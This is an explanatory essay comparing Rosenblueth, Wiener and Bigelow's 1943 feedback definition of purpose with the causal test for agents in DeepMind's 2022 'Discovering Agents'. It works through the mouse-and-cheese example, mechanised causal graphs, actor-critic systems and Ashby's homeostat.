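# DeepMind's "Discovering Agents" (2022) and the cybernetic definition of purpose

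## What did the 1943 feedback definition count as purpose?

*Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper by Kenton, Kumar, Farquhar and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, proposes a definition of an agent and a procedure for finding agents by experiment. It addresses a problem older than AI, which is how to tell a system that pursues a goal from one that merely has effects. A cat and a falling branch can both kill a mouse, and most people would say that only the cat was pursuing it, but it is harder to explain what the difference is.

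In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tied purpose to negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from a goal controls what a system does next, so that the distance shrinks. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg instead asked whether a goal or a plain input-output rule better explains what a system does. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton and colleagues defined agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

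A policy is the rule that determines what a system does based on what it observes. The cat's policy might be "run to where the mouse is heading". An intervention is a change someone makes from outside to see what else changes. Someone who ties a string to the mouse and jerks it to the left to see whether the cat turns is intervening, rather than just observing the chase.

*Discovering Agents* cites later books on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, but not the 1943 paper. A detailed comparison of the two papers therefore has to be reconstructed from their texts, starting with the 1943 paper's claims.

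### Sorting behaviour

In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the seven-page 1943 paper to the wartime work of mathematician Norbert Wiener and engineer Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor. The device was meant to use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. It did not succeed, but working on it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing a gap, in this case between the target and the exploding shell. Their co-author, Arturo Rosenblueth, was a physiologist.

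Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow study an object only through its input (any outside event that modifies it) and its output (any change it produces in its surroundings), ignoring how it works inside. They call this method behaviouristic, in contrast to a "functional" method that examines internal organisation. They define behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. They admit that this covers nearly everything, so the word is useful only when adjectives narrow it.

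"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) first separates active behaviour from passive behaviour. In active behaviour, the object itself supplies the energy of its output. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy came from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive, because it controls energy that stays in the air around it.

Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or in space, with another object or event. For a torpedo, the goal would be contact with a ship.

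Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow reject the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless. A clock is made for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed towards any final condition. A gun can serve a definite purpose, but its owner can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of the gun's own performance. They call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful, and say that engineers coined the word "servomechanism" for machines of this kind.

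Purposeful behaviour divides into two kinds, depending on whether signals from the goal correct it along the way. A snake's strike at a frog is too fast to correct, because it ends before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. A homing torpedo adjusts its course continuously using signals from its target. Only the corrected kind counts as "teleological", an old philosophical word for what happens for the sake of an end.

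Some feedback behaviour is also predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to but shows no sign of extrapolating the path of a moving source. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone, and shooting with a bow or a sling is of a higher order still. An animal's senses limit what it can predict. Prediction requires information about time as well as space, and a bloodhound's sense of smell gives only spatial information, so it can follow a trail but not predict where the trail will lead. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that rats and dogs probably cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this may be part of what separates humans from other mammals.

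### Control by the margin of error

Engineers already used "feedback" for any return of output energy to the input. In an amplifier, the returned portion can have the same sign as the incoming signal, in which case it adds to the signal without correcting anything. This is called positive feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues used "feedback" more narrowly, for cases where the margin of error, meaning the object's current distance from the goal, controls the behaviour and restrains any output that would overshoot.

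The paper has no equations, but a toy model illustrates the idea. Let *x* be the machine's position, *g* the goal and *e* = *g* − *x* the error. At each step the machine moves by *k* times the error, where *k* sets how strongly it reacts, so the new error is (1 − *k*)*e*. With *k* = 0.5 the error halves every time. With *k* = 1.5 the machine overshoots but lands half as far away on the other side, so it still approaches the goal. With *k* = 2.5 the machine always moves toward the goal but overshoots so far that the error grows, from 10 to −15, then 22.5, then −33.75.

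The 1943 paper gives the example of a machine that chases a moving light. It overshoots, receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots by more, and finally misses. Delay can have the same effect as overreaction. If the correction arrives after the machine has swung past the light, it pushes in the direction of the swing, and the feedback becomes positive at the frequencies where this happens. Damping, which is anything that takes energy out of the swing, prevents this.

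"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes the same pattern in patients with a damaged cerebellum. Such a patient looks normal at rest. When asked to carry a glass of water from the table to the mouth, the patient makes wider and wider swings as the glass comes near, and the water spills. The paper suggests that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. According to Wiener's later account, which Nahas (2025) retells in *Organisms as Agents*, Wiener asked whether any illness resembled an overcorrecting machine, and Rosenblueth at once named purpose tremor.

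This is the most impressive thing in the paper, since a claim about torpedoes yielded a hypothesis that physiologists could test. But it both supports and undermines the definition of purpose, because the patient still means to drink even though the control has failed. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whose criticism Nahas discusses, pointed out that the tremor counts as a failure only because the patient has that goal.

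### Who does the interpreting?

The phrase "may be interpreted" makes the definition weak. If an observer's interpretation is enough, a sufficiently imaginative observer could find a goal for the clock. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" concedes that its definition of purposeful behaviour is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but keeps the concept because it is useful. Yet it also calls the torpedo *intrinsically* purposeful and describes the purpose of a voluntary act as a physiological fact. Someone who lifts a glass chooses to drink, and the muscle movements follow. Such a fact concerns the inside of the organism, which the paper's method excludes.

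Nahas objects that "intrinsic" has lost its usual contrast with purpose that comes from outside. Philosophers ordinarily say that a knife gets its purpose from whoever made or uses it, and the torpedo gets its target in the same way. One can defend the 1943 paper by reading the word more modestly, to mean that error correction is part of the torpedo's own performance, whoever picked the target, which does distinguish the torpedo from the gun.

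"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) states that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", but the same paragraph defines a class of purposeful behaviour that has none. One example is a snake that strikes at a frog and gets no signal from it once the strike has begun. Nahas suggests that "feedback" has a different meaning in each statement. On this reading, any purpose needs some signal from the goal, if only to start the action, while teleological behaviour needs signals throughout. That would account for the snake, which saw the frog before it struck, but not for the paper's other example, a machine set to hit a luminous object although the machine is insensitive to light. The machine never receives a signal from the object, which only the person who aimed it saw, and it is hard to see how such a machine differs from a gun.

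### Purpose without causes

The 1943 paper's strangest claim, on its second-to-last page, is that purposefulness as it defines the term is "quite independent of causality, initial or final". Teleology had fallen into discredit because people took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one, as if catching the prey caused the chase. Scientists rightly rejected backward causation, but they also stopped studying purpose. Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to revive that study, so they treat the goal as a final condition that behaviour reaches, and they insist that a teleological system can be fully deterministic.

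None of this required them to renounce causality altogether. They could have said that the present error causes the present correction, which involves no backward cause. Nahas, who also finds the claim needlessly radical, considers what else they might have meant. They may have been contrasting one-way causation with the circular causation in a feedback loop, but the sentence is about purposefulness in general, which includes the snake's strike, where there is no loop. They may have regarded talk of purpose only as useful description. Nahas prefers a third interpretation, in which causality belongs to the functional method and purpose to the behaviouristic one, so that anyone who asks whether a goal is a cause has mixed up two ways of studying a thing. The paper's closing sentence favours this interpretation, because it describes causality as a functional relationship and assigns teleology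 to behaviour.

Even so, the disclaimer fits badly with the definition of feedback, in which the error *controls* the behaviour and signals from the goal *modify* and *guide* it. These verbs are all causal. A torpedo that follows a ship and a torpedo on a fixed course that happens to cross the ship's path may leave identical tracks on a single run, but only the first is controlled by its error. To tell them apart, someone would have to move the ship. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) does not draw this conclusion, although its distinction depends on it.

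### Taylor's objections

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, attacked the definition in the same journal seven years later, partly for being too broad. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that a perfectly still object surrounded by moving ones would exhibit "behaviour", since it changes with respect to its surroundings. This example is harmless because purpose requires active behaviour, and a still object supplies no output energy. His stronger objection concerned "correlation", the word used to define a goal. The 1943 paper never defines it, and Taylor took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. On that reading, almost any outcome qualifies. Nahas reports two of his examples: a roulette wheel with a weight added to it, and a clock that happens to break down at midnight on the first of January. Both would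 count as purposeful because they reach a definite correlation with something.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor, without Bigelow, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950). According to Nahas, they accepted the weighted roulette as purposeful and placed it with the compass needle in a new class of passive purposeful behaviour. They also insisted that purpose be "recognizable from the nature of the act", without any study of the acting object's structure. Accepting the roulette makes their position consistent but concedes Taylor's point about the definition's breadth. The broken clock also remains a problem. An observer limited to the act would have to restart the clock from other hours to see whether it still stopped at midnight, and the 1943 definition doesn't require a second trial.

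Later theorists did add that requirement. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, describes two standard conditions. The system must be able to reach its end state from many starting points, and it must compensate for disturbances. The broken clock fails these conditions, but a marble in a bowl and a pendulum coming to rest both meet them. The 1943 scheme would have classed a nudged marble as passive, and therefore not purposeful. Rosenblueth and Wiener could no longer exclude the marble on those grounds once they had counted the compass needle as purposeful.

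Further conditions have not helped much. The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed that at least two independent variables must govern the system. Bedau replies with a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, and he adds a magnet under a steel bob in case two independent restoring forces are required. Nagel later required the balance to come from the system's own construction, as it does in a steam engine's speed governor, and not from laws of nature alone. Bedau points out that the marble's balance also depends on construction, since breaking the bowl destroys it.

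The definition also has the opposite problem, because it leaves out clear cases of purpose. It treats the goal as an object or event in the surroundings with which the system comes into correlation, and Nahas lists this among the problems Taylor raised. In 1918 the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry gave the example of a person hunting for a pin when there is no pin. The hunt is as purposeful as any other, but there is nothing to reach and no signal from the goal to reduce the error. Requiring purpose to be visible in the act helps an observer recognise the hunting, but does not solve the problem of the missing object.

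In a rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had cleared up part of the difficulty, and he accepted the rebuke that he had offered no conception of purpose himself. He now gave one based on desire and belief, taking belief so broadly that a man whose chair collapses under him had "believed" it would hold. This conception handles the pin easily, since people can want and believe in things that are not there, but it is no longer obvious that a torpedo has a purpose. Taylor also still doubted whether anyone can identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo that hits a ship has also used up some of its fuel, and an observer who sees a single run and does not know what torpedoes are for has no reason to think the goal was hitting the ship rather than using the fuel.

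## How does "Discovering Agents" test for an agent?

Someone who could rearrange the torpedo's surroundings would have a better chance of learning its goal than someone who could only watch it run. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of an agent on such experiments.

"Discovering Agents" starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an agent acts for reasons, meaning that it does something because it expects a result it wants. Expecting and wanting are hard to observe, but an experimenter can change the effects of an action and see whether the policy changes too. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably choose a different price if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to price, so the paper's definition counts it as an agent. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water is not an agent, because it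 would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

"Discovering Agents" addresses a practical problem in AI safety. Researchers use causal influence diagrams, which show an agent's decisions, the outcomes it values and the events in between, to work out what the agent has an incentive to do. Modellers often just assume which parts of a system are agents, and a wrong assumption can make the analysis wrong.

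### The mouse on the ice

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (*D*). The floor is icy, so the mouse's new position (*X*) matches its choice with probability *p* = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is in the right square with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise in the left one. *U* is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

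A mouse that chooses to go right can succeed in two ways. It can reach the right square and find the cheese there (probability *pq* = 0.675), or it can slip left when the cheese happens to be on the left (probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.025). The total is 0.70, against 0.30 for choosing left. If someone changes where the cheese is likely to be so that *q* = 0.1, choosing right succeeds with probability only 0.30, and a mouse that knows this goes left. The same happens if the ice becomes so slippery that *p* = 0.25. If both changes happen together, right is the better choice again, because a mouse that heads right will usually slip left, where the cheese usually is.

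The advantage of right over left is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), so right is better when *p* and *q* are both above one half or both below it. Many changes therefore leave the policy the same. If *p* falls only to 0.6, for example, choosing right still succeeds 58% of the time. In a summary for an online forum, *Discovering Agents*, zac_kenton (2022) writes a little imprecisely that the mouse adapts if it knows the ice has become more slippery. With these numbers, it adapts only once it slips more often than not. An experimenter who tried only mild changes could wrongly conclude that the mouse was not an agent.

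### Diagrams with mechanisms

An ordinary causal diagram of this example has an arrow from *D* to *X* and one from *X* to *U*. The diagram shows that the mouse's position depends on its choice, but not whether the mouse would choose differently if that dependence changed. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this problem for games, and *Discovering Agents* uses a variant of its method.

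A mechanised causal graph contains object-level variables and mechanism variables. Object-level variables, here *D*, *X* and *U*, take a value in a single episode. Each has exactly one mechanism variable, which represents how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of *X* is the slipperiness *p*, the mechanism of *U* is the cheese distribution *q*, and the mechanism of *D* is the mouse's policy. Mechanisms can influence one another. In the mouse's graph, *p* and *q* each have an arrow to the policy. The influence can also be circular, as when two players each adjust to the other's policy.

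Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. For example, the law that relates temperature to altitude is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. Kenton and colleagues argue that this assumption fails wherever there is an agent, because an agent's policy depends on how the rest of its world works.

An experimenter can intervene in two ways. One is to change a mechanism, or how the world works, and let the mouse find out before it settles on a policy. The other is to set an object-level variable in one episode, after the policy is settled. Suppose the same mouse goes through the same three squares many times and learns only from past episodes. Moving the cheese to the left in every episode changes a mechanism, and the mouse can adapt. Putting the mouse in the left square once, after it has finished learning, changes only its position in that episode,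 and the mouse cannot adapt. So only changes to mechanisms can reveal an agent, and a system that has stopped learning will not respond to them unless one also counts the process that created it.

Two readers of zac_kenton's forum post doubted that real systems divide up so neatly. One of them, Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, objected in a comment that someone must first decide what counts as a system's policy, and that this may have no right answer. Tom Everitt, a co-author of *Discovering Agents*, replied that the division comes from repetition. The paper's appendix describes an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its policy in round two depends on its choice and reward in round one. If the modeller leaves out the round-one variables and merges the mechanisms of the two rounds, an arrow from the reward mechanism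 to the policy remains.

This reply works for a mouse that runs the same course a thousand times. It is less convincing for the case Roman Leventov raised in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Discovering Agents*. People can reflect on a single event and change their policy at once, which makes it hard to separate what happens within an episode from what happens between episodes.

### Goals and means

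Both *p* and *q* affect the mouse's policy, but only the cheese is its goal, and its position is just a way of getting there. Kenton and colleagues separate goals from means by cutting causal links and checking whether the mouse still adapts. Take an arrow from the mechanism of some variable *W* to the mechanism of another variable *V*. It is a terminal edge if it passes two tests:

- *V*'s mechanism still responds to *W*'s mechanism after the experimenter has stopped *W* from affecting anything else.
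- *V*'s mechanism no longer responds to *W*'s mechanism once the experimenter has stopped *V* from affecting anything else.

The arrow from the cheese distribution to the policy passes both tests. In the first, *U* affects nothing else in the model, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse still responds when the cheese moves. In the second, suppose someone carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. Its choice now has no effect, so it has no reason to change its policy when the cheese moves.

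The arrow from slipperiness to the policy fails the first test. Suppose someone hands out cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse is standing. Its position no longer affects whether it eats, and a mouse that knows this will ignore the ice. If the mouse had wanted to be in the right square for its own sake, it would have kept adjusting to the ice.

The second test excludes things that respond to a change, but not for the sake of any effect. Suppose a wooden flap replaces the mouse. Damp from the cheese warps the flap, so it swings differently when the cheese moves. The flap would still warp this way if its swing affected nothing, so it has no terminal edge and is not making a decision.

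### From experiments to agents

Algorithm 1 turns the results of interventions into a mechanised causal graph. It draws an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first changes the distribution of the second while all other variables are held fixed at some setting. The mouse example has six variables and therefore thirty ordered pairs, of which seven get an arrow. Two arrows run along the chain from choice to position to cheese, three run from the mechanisms to their own variables, and two run from *p* and *q* to the policy. The algorithm then checks that the graph has the right form and returns an error if, for example, an object-level variable influences a mechanism. It then applies the two cutting tests to every arrow between mechanisms. For the mouse, only the arrow from *q* to the policy is terminal.

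Algorithm 2 needs no further experiments. For each terminal edge, it labels the variable whose mechanism responds as a decision and the variable whose mechanism prompts the response as a utility, meaning an outcome that some agent values for its own sake. It labels all other variables as chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by a chain of terminal edges belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, the algorithm finds one agent, with decision *D* and utility *U*, and labels *X* as a chance variable.

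A reader of the forum post asked how much computation this would take. zac_kenton estimated, without having considered it in detail, that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. But for each pair, Algorithm 1 may also have to try every setting of the other variables. With *N* two-valued variables, there are 2 to the power *N* − 2 such settings, which is more than 260,000 for twenty variables. The paper mentions faster methods that rely on extra assumptions.

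*Discovering Agents* contains theorems and worked models but no experiments on trained systems. Kenton and colleagues wrote down the equations for each example and derived what the algorithms would return. Leventov complained that the phrases "empirical data" and "real systems" suggest the paper does more than this. Everitt replied, in the comments on *Discovering Agents*, that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment, and that the experiment is valuable mainly because someone could run it in principle, which makes the concept of an agent more precise. That is a reasonable defence of a definition, but nobody has shown the procedure working on a system whose structure they did not already know.

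### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 in Kenton and colleagues' paper concerns a system that really is a game, with agents, decisions and utilities. It proves that running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 recovers that game exactly if five assumptions hold:

1. Different agents have separate stakes. If one links each decision to the utilities that it affects and that the same agent cares about, the result is one connected cluster per agent, with at least one decision and one utility in each.
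2. Every agent learns of every change to the mechanisms and responds with a policy that maximises its expected utility, given the policies of the others.
3. Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch policies without a reason.
4. Only the mechanisms of decisions have incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The mouse example shows how the proof uses these assumptions. By the fifth assumption, an experimenter can remove the slipping and put the cheese on the same side every time. A mouse that maximises expected utility then goes to that side. Its policy has to change when the cheese is moved to the other side, so Algorithm 1 must find the arrow. If the mouse's choice has no effect, all its policies are equally good, and the third assumption keeps it from switching between them at random.

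The fourth assumption rules out false positives by stipulating that only a decision can look like one to the algorithm. Kenton and colleagues say that under weaker conditions the procedure still finds decisions but may also label other things as decisions. The theorem also starts from a system known to be a game, so it cannot show that whatever the procedure picks out in an unfamiliar system deserves to be called an agent. The abstract of the later journal version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), is more careful than the 2022 abstract, adding that the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

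Kenton and colleagues use an assistance game to show what happens when the first assumption fails. In this game, a human and a robot take turns to act. Both want what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it by watching the human's choices. Because all their decisions serve the same utility, terminal edges connect them all, and Algorithm 2 merges the human and the robot into a single agent. The authors believe that the mechanised graph is correct here and that the mistake is in the rule for grouping decisions. They suggest that a condition on what each agent remembers might separate the human from the robot, but leave this to future work.

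The procedure can also miss an agent. If someone's choice affects their own utility only by changing another agent's policy, Algorithm 2 classifies both the choice and the utility as chance variables.

### One agent or two?

The paper gives an instructive example from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In an actor-critic system, one component (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another (the actor) uses these predictions to pick an action. The action *A* leads to a state *S*, which determines the reward *R*. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as maximising *Y*, the predicted reward for the action it picks, and the critic as maximising *W* = −(*R* − *Y*)², which is highest when the prediction matches the actual reward.

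In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a reasonable-looking diagram of this system gives the wrong answer. The diagram treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of its environment. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) says that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can influence its utility by way of that variable. In Christiano's diagram, neither the state nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's decision to its utility, so the analysis finds no incentive to influence them. Yet the system as a whole clearly steers towards states with high reward.

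Algorithms 1 and 2 find two agents. The critic's policy responds to a change in how actions lead to states, because that changes the rewards the critic has to predict. The actor's policy does not respond if the critic's policy stays fixed, because the actor only follows the critic's predictions. One terminal edge runs from the mechanism of *Y* to the actor's policy, and another runs from the mechanism of *W* to the critic's policy. Nothing connects these edges, so the actor and the critic count as separate agents. This explains what was wrong with the diagram but doesn't provide a correct incentive analysis, since the 2021 concept applies only to diagrams with one agent.

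Kenton and colleagues also offer a simpler diagram with only the action, state and reward. It contains one agent, which chooses actions to maximise reward and has an incentive to influence the state. The number of agents therefore depends on which variables the modeller includes.

### Why the simpler diagram works

The single-agent diagram is intuitively preferable, but Kenton and colleagues did not prove that it was legitimate. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove this in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a coarse model as a valid abstraction of a detailed one if the two give matching results under interventions. Changing a mechanism in the detailed model and then translating the outcome into coarse terms must give the same result as translating the change first and then running the coarse model.

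In the actor-critic system, let *s*₀ and *s*₁ be the probabilities that actions 0 and 1 lead to state 1, and let *r*₀ and *r*₁ be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1. An accurate critic values action 0 at *s*₀*r*₁ + (1 − *s*₀)*r*₀ and action 1 at *s*₁*r*₁ + (1 − *s*₁)*r*₀, and the actor picks the action with the higher value. A single agent that maximises expected reward compares the same two numbers. For example, if only state 1 brings a reward and actions 0 and 1 reach it with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6, the actor and the single agent both choose action 1, and swapping the probabilities makes both choose action 0.

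The proof assumes that the critic is accurate. If someone tampered with the critic's predictions, the actor would follow the false values, and the coarse model could not represent this because it has no variable for the critic.

Jørgensen and colleagues also address a loophole in their definition of an agent, which requires only that a variable's mechanism respond rationally to some utility function. If the utility is constant, every response is equally rational, so even a coin would count as an agent. This description can't be wrong, because it predicts nothing about how the coin will land. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour, given the same observations, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This restores the 2022 requirement that an agent adapt. They also prove that combining parts with fixed rules cannot produce a non-trivial agent,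 provided the coarse model keeps all the detail in the variables on which the supposed agent's choice depends.

Their framework can also measure how closely a group behaves like a single agent. In a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens, they treated each country as one agent and predicted how its pollution would change when the citizens' preferences changed. When countries decided by the median vote, the errors were 89% smaller than those of a baseline that predicted no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the predictions were 9% worse than the baseline.

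Treating two agents as one, as Algorithm 2 did with the human and the robot, can give the wrong prediction even when both want exactly the same thing. In a further example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and share a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick 1 for both, but two separate agents can get stuck at 0 because neither gains by switching alone. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the merged model becomes valid if each agent, when choosing, correctly assumes that the other will adapt to its choice.

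## Where do the feedback and causal tests disagree?

Negative feedback uses a fixed rule to correct the state of the world. The causal test depends on whether the system would change that rule if its actions had different effects.

Suppose a room is 4 degrees too cold, and at each step a thermostat runs the heater just long enough to halve the error. The error falls from 4 degrees to 2, then 1, then 0.5. Now suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room by as much as it used to warm it. The thermostat still responds to each error by running the heater for as long as it did before, so each step now increases the error by half. Starting from 4 degrees, the error grows to 6, then 9, then 13.5.

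The first run is purposeful by Rosenblueth and colleagues' 1943 definition, because the error controls the heater and shrinks. In the second run the error still controls the heater, but the feedback is now positive, and the run is therefore not purposeful. The thermostat is the same in both runs, so the 1943 verdict depends on the kind of heater attached to it. The thermostat isn't an agent in either run under the causal test, because its rule never changed. An agent that knew about the rewiring would have reversed its commands, and the error would have gone back to halving.

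Smaller disturbances don't reveal this difference. If someone opens a window, the thermostat runs the heater for longer, which looks like adaptation but is the same rule applied to a bigger error. A modeller could try to classify the thermostat as an agent by treating the amount of heating, rather than the rule, as its policy. The 2022 procedure guards against this by also checking whether a system still responds when its actions have no effect. With the window open and the heater unplugged, the thermostat would keep calling for heat, whereas a person who knew the heater was unplugged wouldn't try to use it.

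### Six systems

Some of the verdicts below are inferences from the definitions, because the 1943 paper doesn't mention thermostats and the 2022 paper doesn't mention torpedoes. "Stated" means that the verdict appears in the paper itself. A policy's weights are the numbers that training adjusts.

| System | 1943 feedback test | 2022 causal test |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Purposeful: the error controls the heater (inferred) | Not an agent: it would not adapt to a reversed heater (stated) |
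| Homing torpedo | Purposeful: signals from the target correct its course (stated) | Not an agent: with its rudder reversed, it would steer away from the ship (inferred) |
| Mouse that makes one choice, with no feedback during the act | Purposeful but not teleological, like the snake's strike (inferred) | Agent: it would choose differently if it knew that the ice or the cheese had changed (stated) |
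| Person | Purposeful: people choose a goal and their movements follow (stated) | Agent: people usually adapt when they learn that their actions have new effects (stated) |
| Trained policy with fixed weights | Purposeful if the distance from a goal controls its actions (inferred) | Generally not an agent: it can no longer adapt (stated) |
| Training process that made the policy | Purposeful if an error signal steers it (inferred) | Agent: training in a changed environment produces a different policy (stated) |

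Something can pass either test and fail the other. The torpedo passes only the feedback test, because it corrects its errors using a fixed rule. The mouse adapts its rule, so it passes the causal test even though it corrects nothing during the act. People can adapt before any error occurs. Someone who hears that a plumber has swapped the hot and cold taps will reach for the other tap before feeling any water.

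People can adapt when their controls are reversed. A sailor who moves from a wheel to a tiller soon learns to push the opposite way. This weakens a reply that a defender of the 1943 definition might make, that a torpedo with a reversed rudder is just a broken torpedo.

### Does a thermostat inherit its designers' agency?

Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat as an agent if its creation process is included. If the heater had cooled the room and the designers had known this, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together adapt. Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Including the creation process also matters in practice, because a trained policy with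 fixed weights can pursue a goal very effectively, and a safety researcher who tested only the finished policy might conclude that there was no agent to worry about.

But if the makers are included, almost every artefact counts as an agent. The 1943 paper excluded the clock, but clockmakers would have cut different gears if days were longer, so a clock with its makers is an agent. Even a thermometer, which controls nothing, counts as a decision in one of the 2022 paper's own models, because its maker would have produced a different one for a different scale. If someone picked the rock in the pipe to fit, they would have picked a bigger one for a wider pipe, so that rock and the person who picked it form an agent. An identical rock that rolled into place does not, although no experiment on the rock itself could distinguish the two cases.

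To run the causal test on a thermostat and its designers, someone would have to tell the designers about the new heaters and wait for them to produce a new model. The thermostat already on the wall would not change, so the result mostly shows whether the designers adapt.

Ryan Carey raised a related problem in a comment on the forum summary by Kenton and colleagues. An action can't influence its own causes, so whatever shapes a policy can at most be a representation of what the action will do, and someone has to decide what counts as a representation. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than how to identify them.

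Tom Everitt replied that evolution would have produced other reflexes in another environment. He therefore traced the agency of both the reflex and the ant back to evolution, much as he traced a thermostat's to its designers. He suggested a narrower category of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves rather than inheriting their agency from evolution, design or training. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably wouldn't quite. Everitt called these thoughts half-developed.

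His reply explains where the reflex got its agency, but it doesn't settle Carey's question of whether the reflex is a policy at all. The idea of proper agents is more promising, since it would exclude the clock, the thermometer and the thermostat. But it requires distinguishing a system that adapts from a creation process that runs again, and it is hard to say which is happening when a mouse learns over a thousand trials.

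MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, including Everitt, later replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a scale in a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. Following Dennett, they distinguish agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They propose measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. They rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. This scale fits common sense better than the earlier verdict, but it no longer determines which systems are agents.

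### What counts as the policy?

Carey also worried that a physical system doesn't come divided into policy and behaviour, and Everitt answered by looking at repeated choices. Suppose a program can play either of two slot machines. It plays each one 100 times and then sticks with the one that paid more, choosing the left one in a tie. If the left machine pays better, the program settles on the left, and it still plays the left if someone then swaps the payouts for a single play. If someone swaps the payouts before the program starts, it settles on the right. The policy is the choice the program has settled on, and the behaviour is what it does in a single play.

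Appendix B of the 2022 paper builds this distinction into the graph of a similar game when it merges the mechanisms of two rounds. Changing the merged payouts changes them in both rounds, so that the policy can adapt. The merged policy is the one observed in round two, after the learning. The remaining arrow from payouts to policy is a terminal edge, so the procedure labels the choice a decision and the reward a utility.

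This gives "policy" a definite meaning, but only after the modeller has decided where learning stops. The slot-machine program's full instructions, to try both machines and stick with the better one, never change. A modeller who treats the whole run as one episode will therefore find a fixed rule, as in the thermostat, and no agent. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that someone can clearly measure and set, and warn that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure finds agents. They don't offer a rule for where one episode ends and the next begins.

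### Ashby's second feedback loop

Kenton and colleagues summarise cybernetics as the view that an agent's behaviour adapts to achieve an objective. They say their own definition could be read as an alternative to this view or an elaboration of it. "Elaboration" seems more accurate, because the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, whom they cite, built a machine in the 1940s that could adapt to a reversed connection.

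Ashby's homeostat had four units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position controlled the currents that turned the other magnets. With suitable connections, the magnets returned to the centre after a push, which is ordinary negative feedback. The machine also had a slower feedback loop. When a magnet swung more than about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay moved that unit's switch to its next position, which changed the strength and direction of the unit's incoming connections. The switch kept moving until the magnet came back. The four switches had 25 positions each, giving 390,625 combinations, and Ashby took the settings from a table of random numbers. He called systems of this kind ultrastable.

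In one experiment, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and pushed its magnet, which returned to the centre. He then reversed a connection, so that every correction drove the magnet further away, as in the house with the rewired heater. The magnet swung past the limit and the switch moved to a new setting, which happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth restored stability.

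Ashby himself contrasted the homeostat with ordinary feedback. If someone wires an automatic pilot to the ailerons (the wing flaps that roll a plane) the wrong way round, it will make every roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat would make the roll worse only until the growing error changed its settings. Ashby also compared the homeostat to a rat that has learned to find food down the right fork of a maze and must now learn to go left. This closely resembles the mouse and cheese example in "Discovering Agents".

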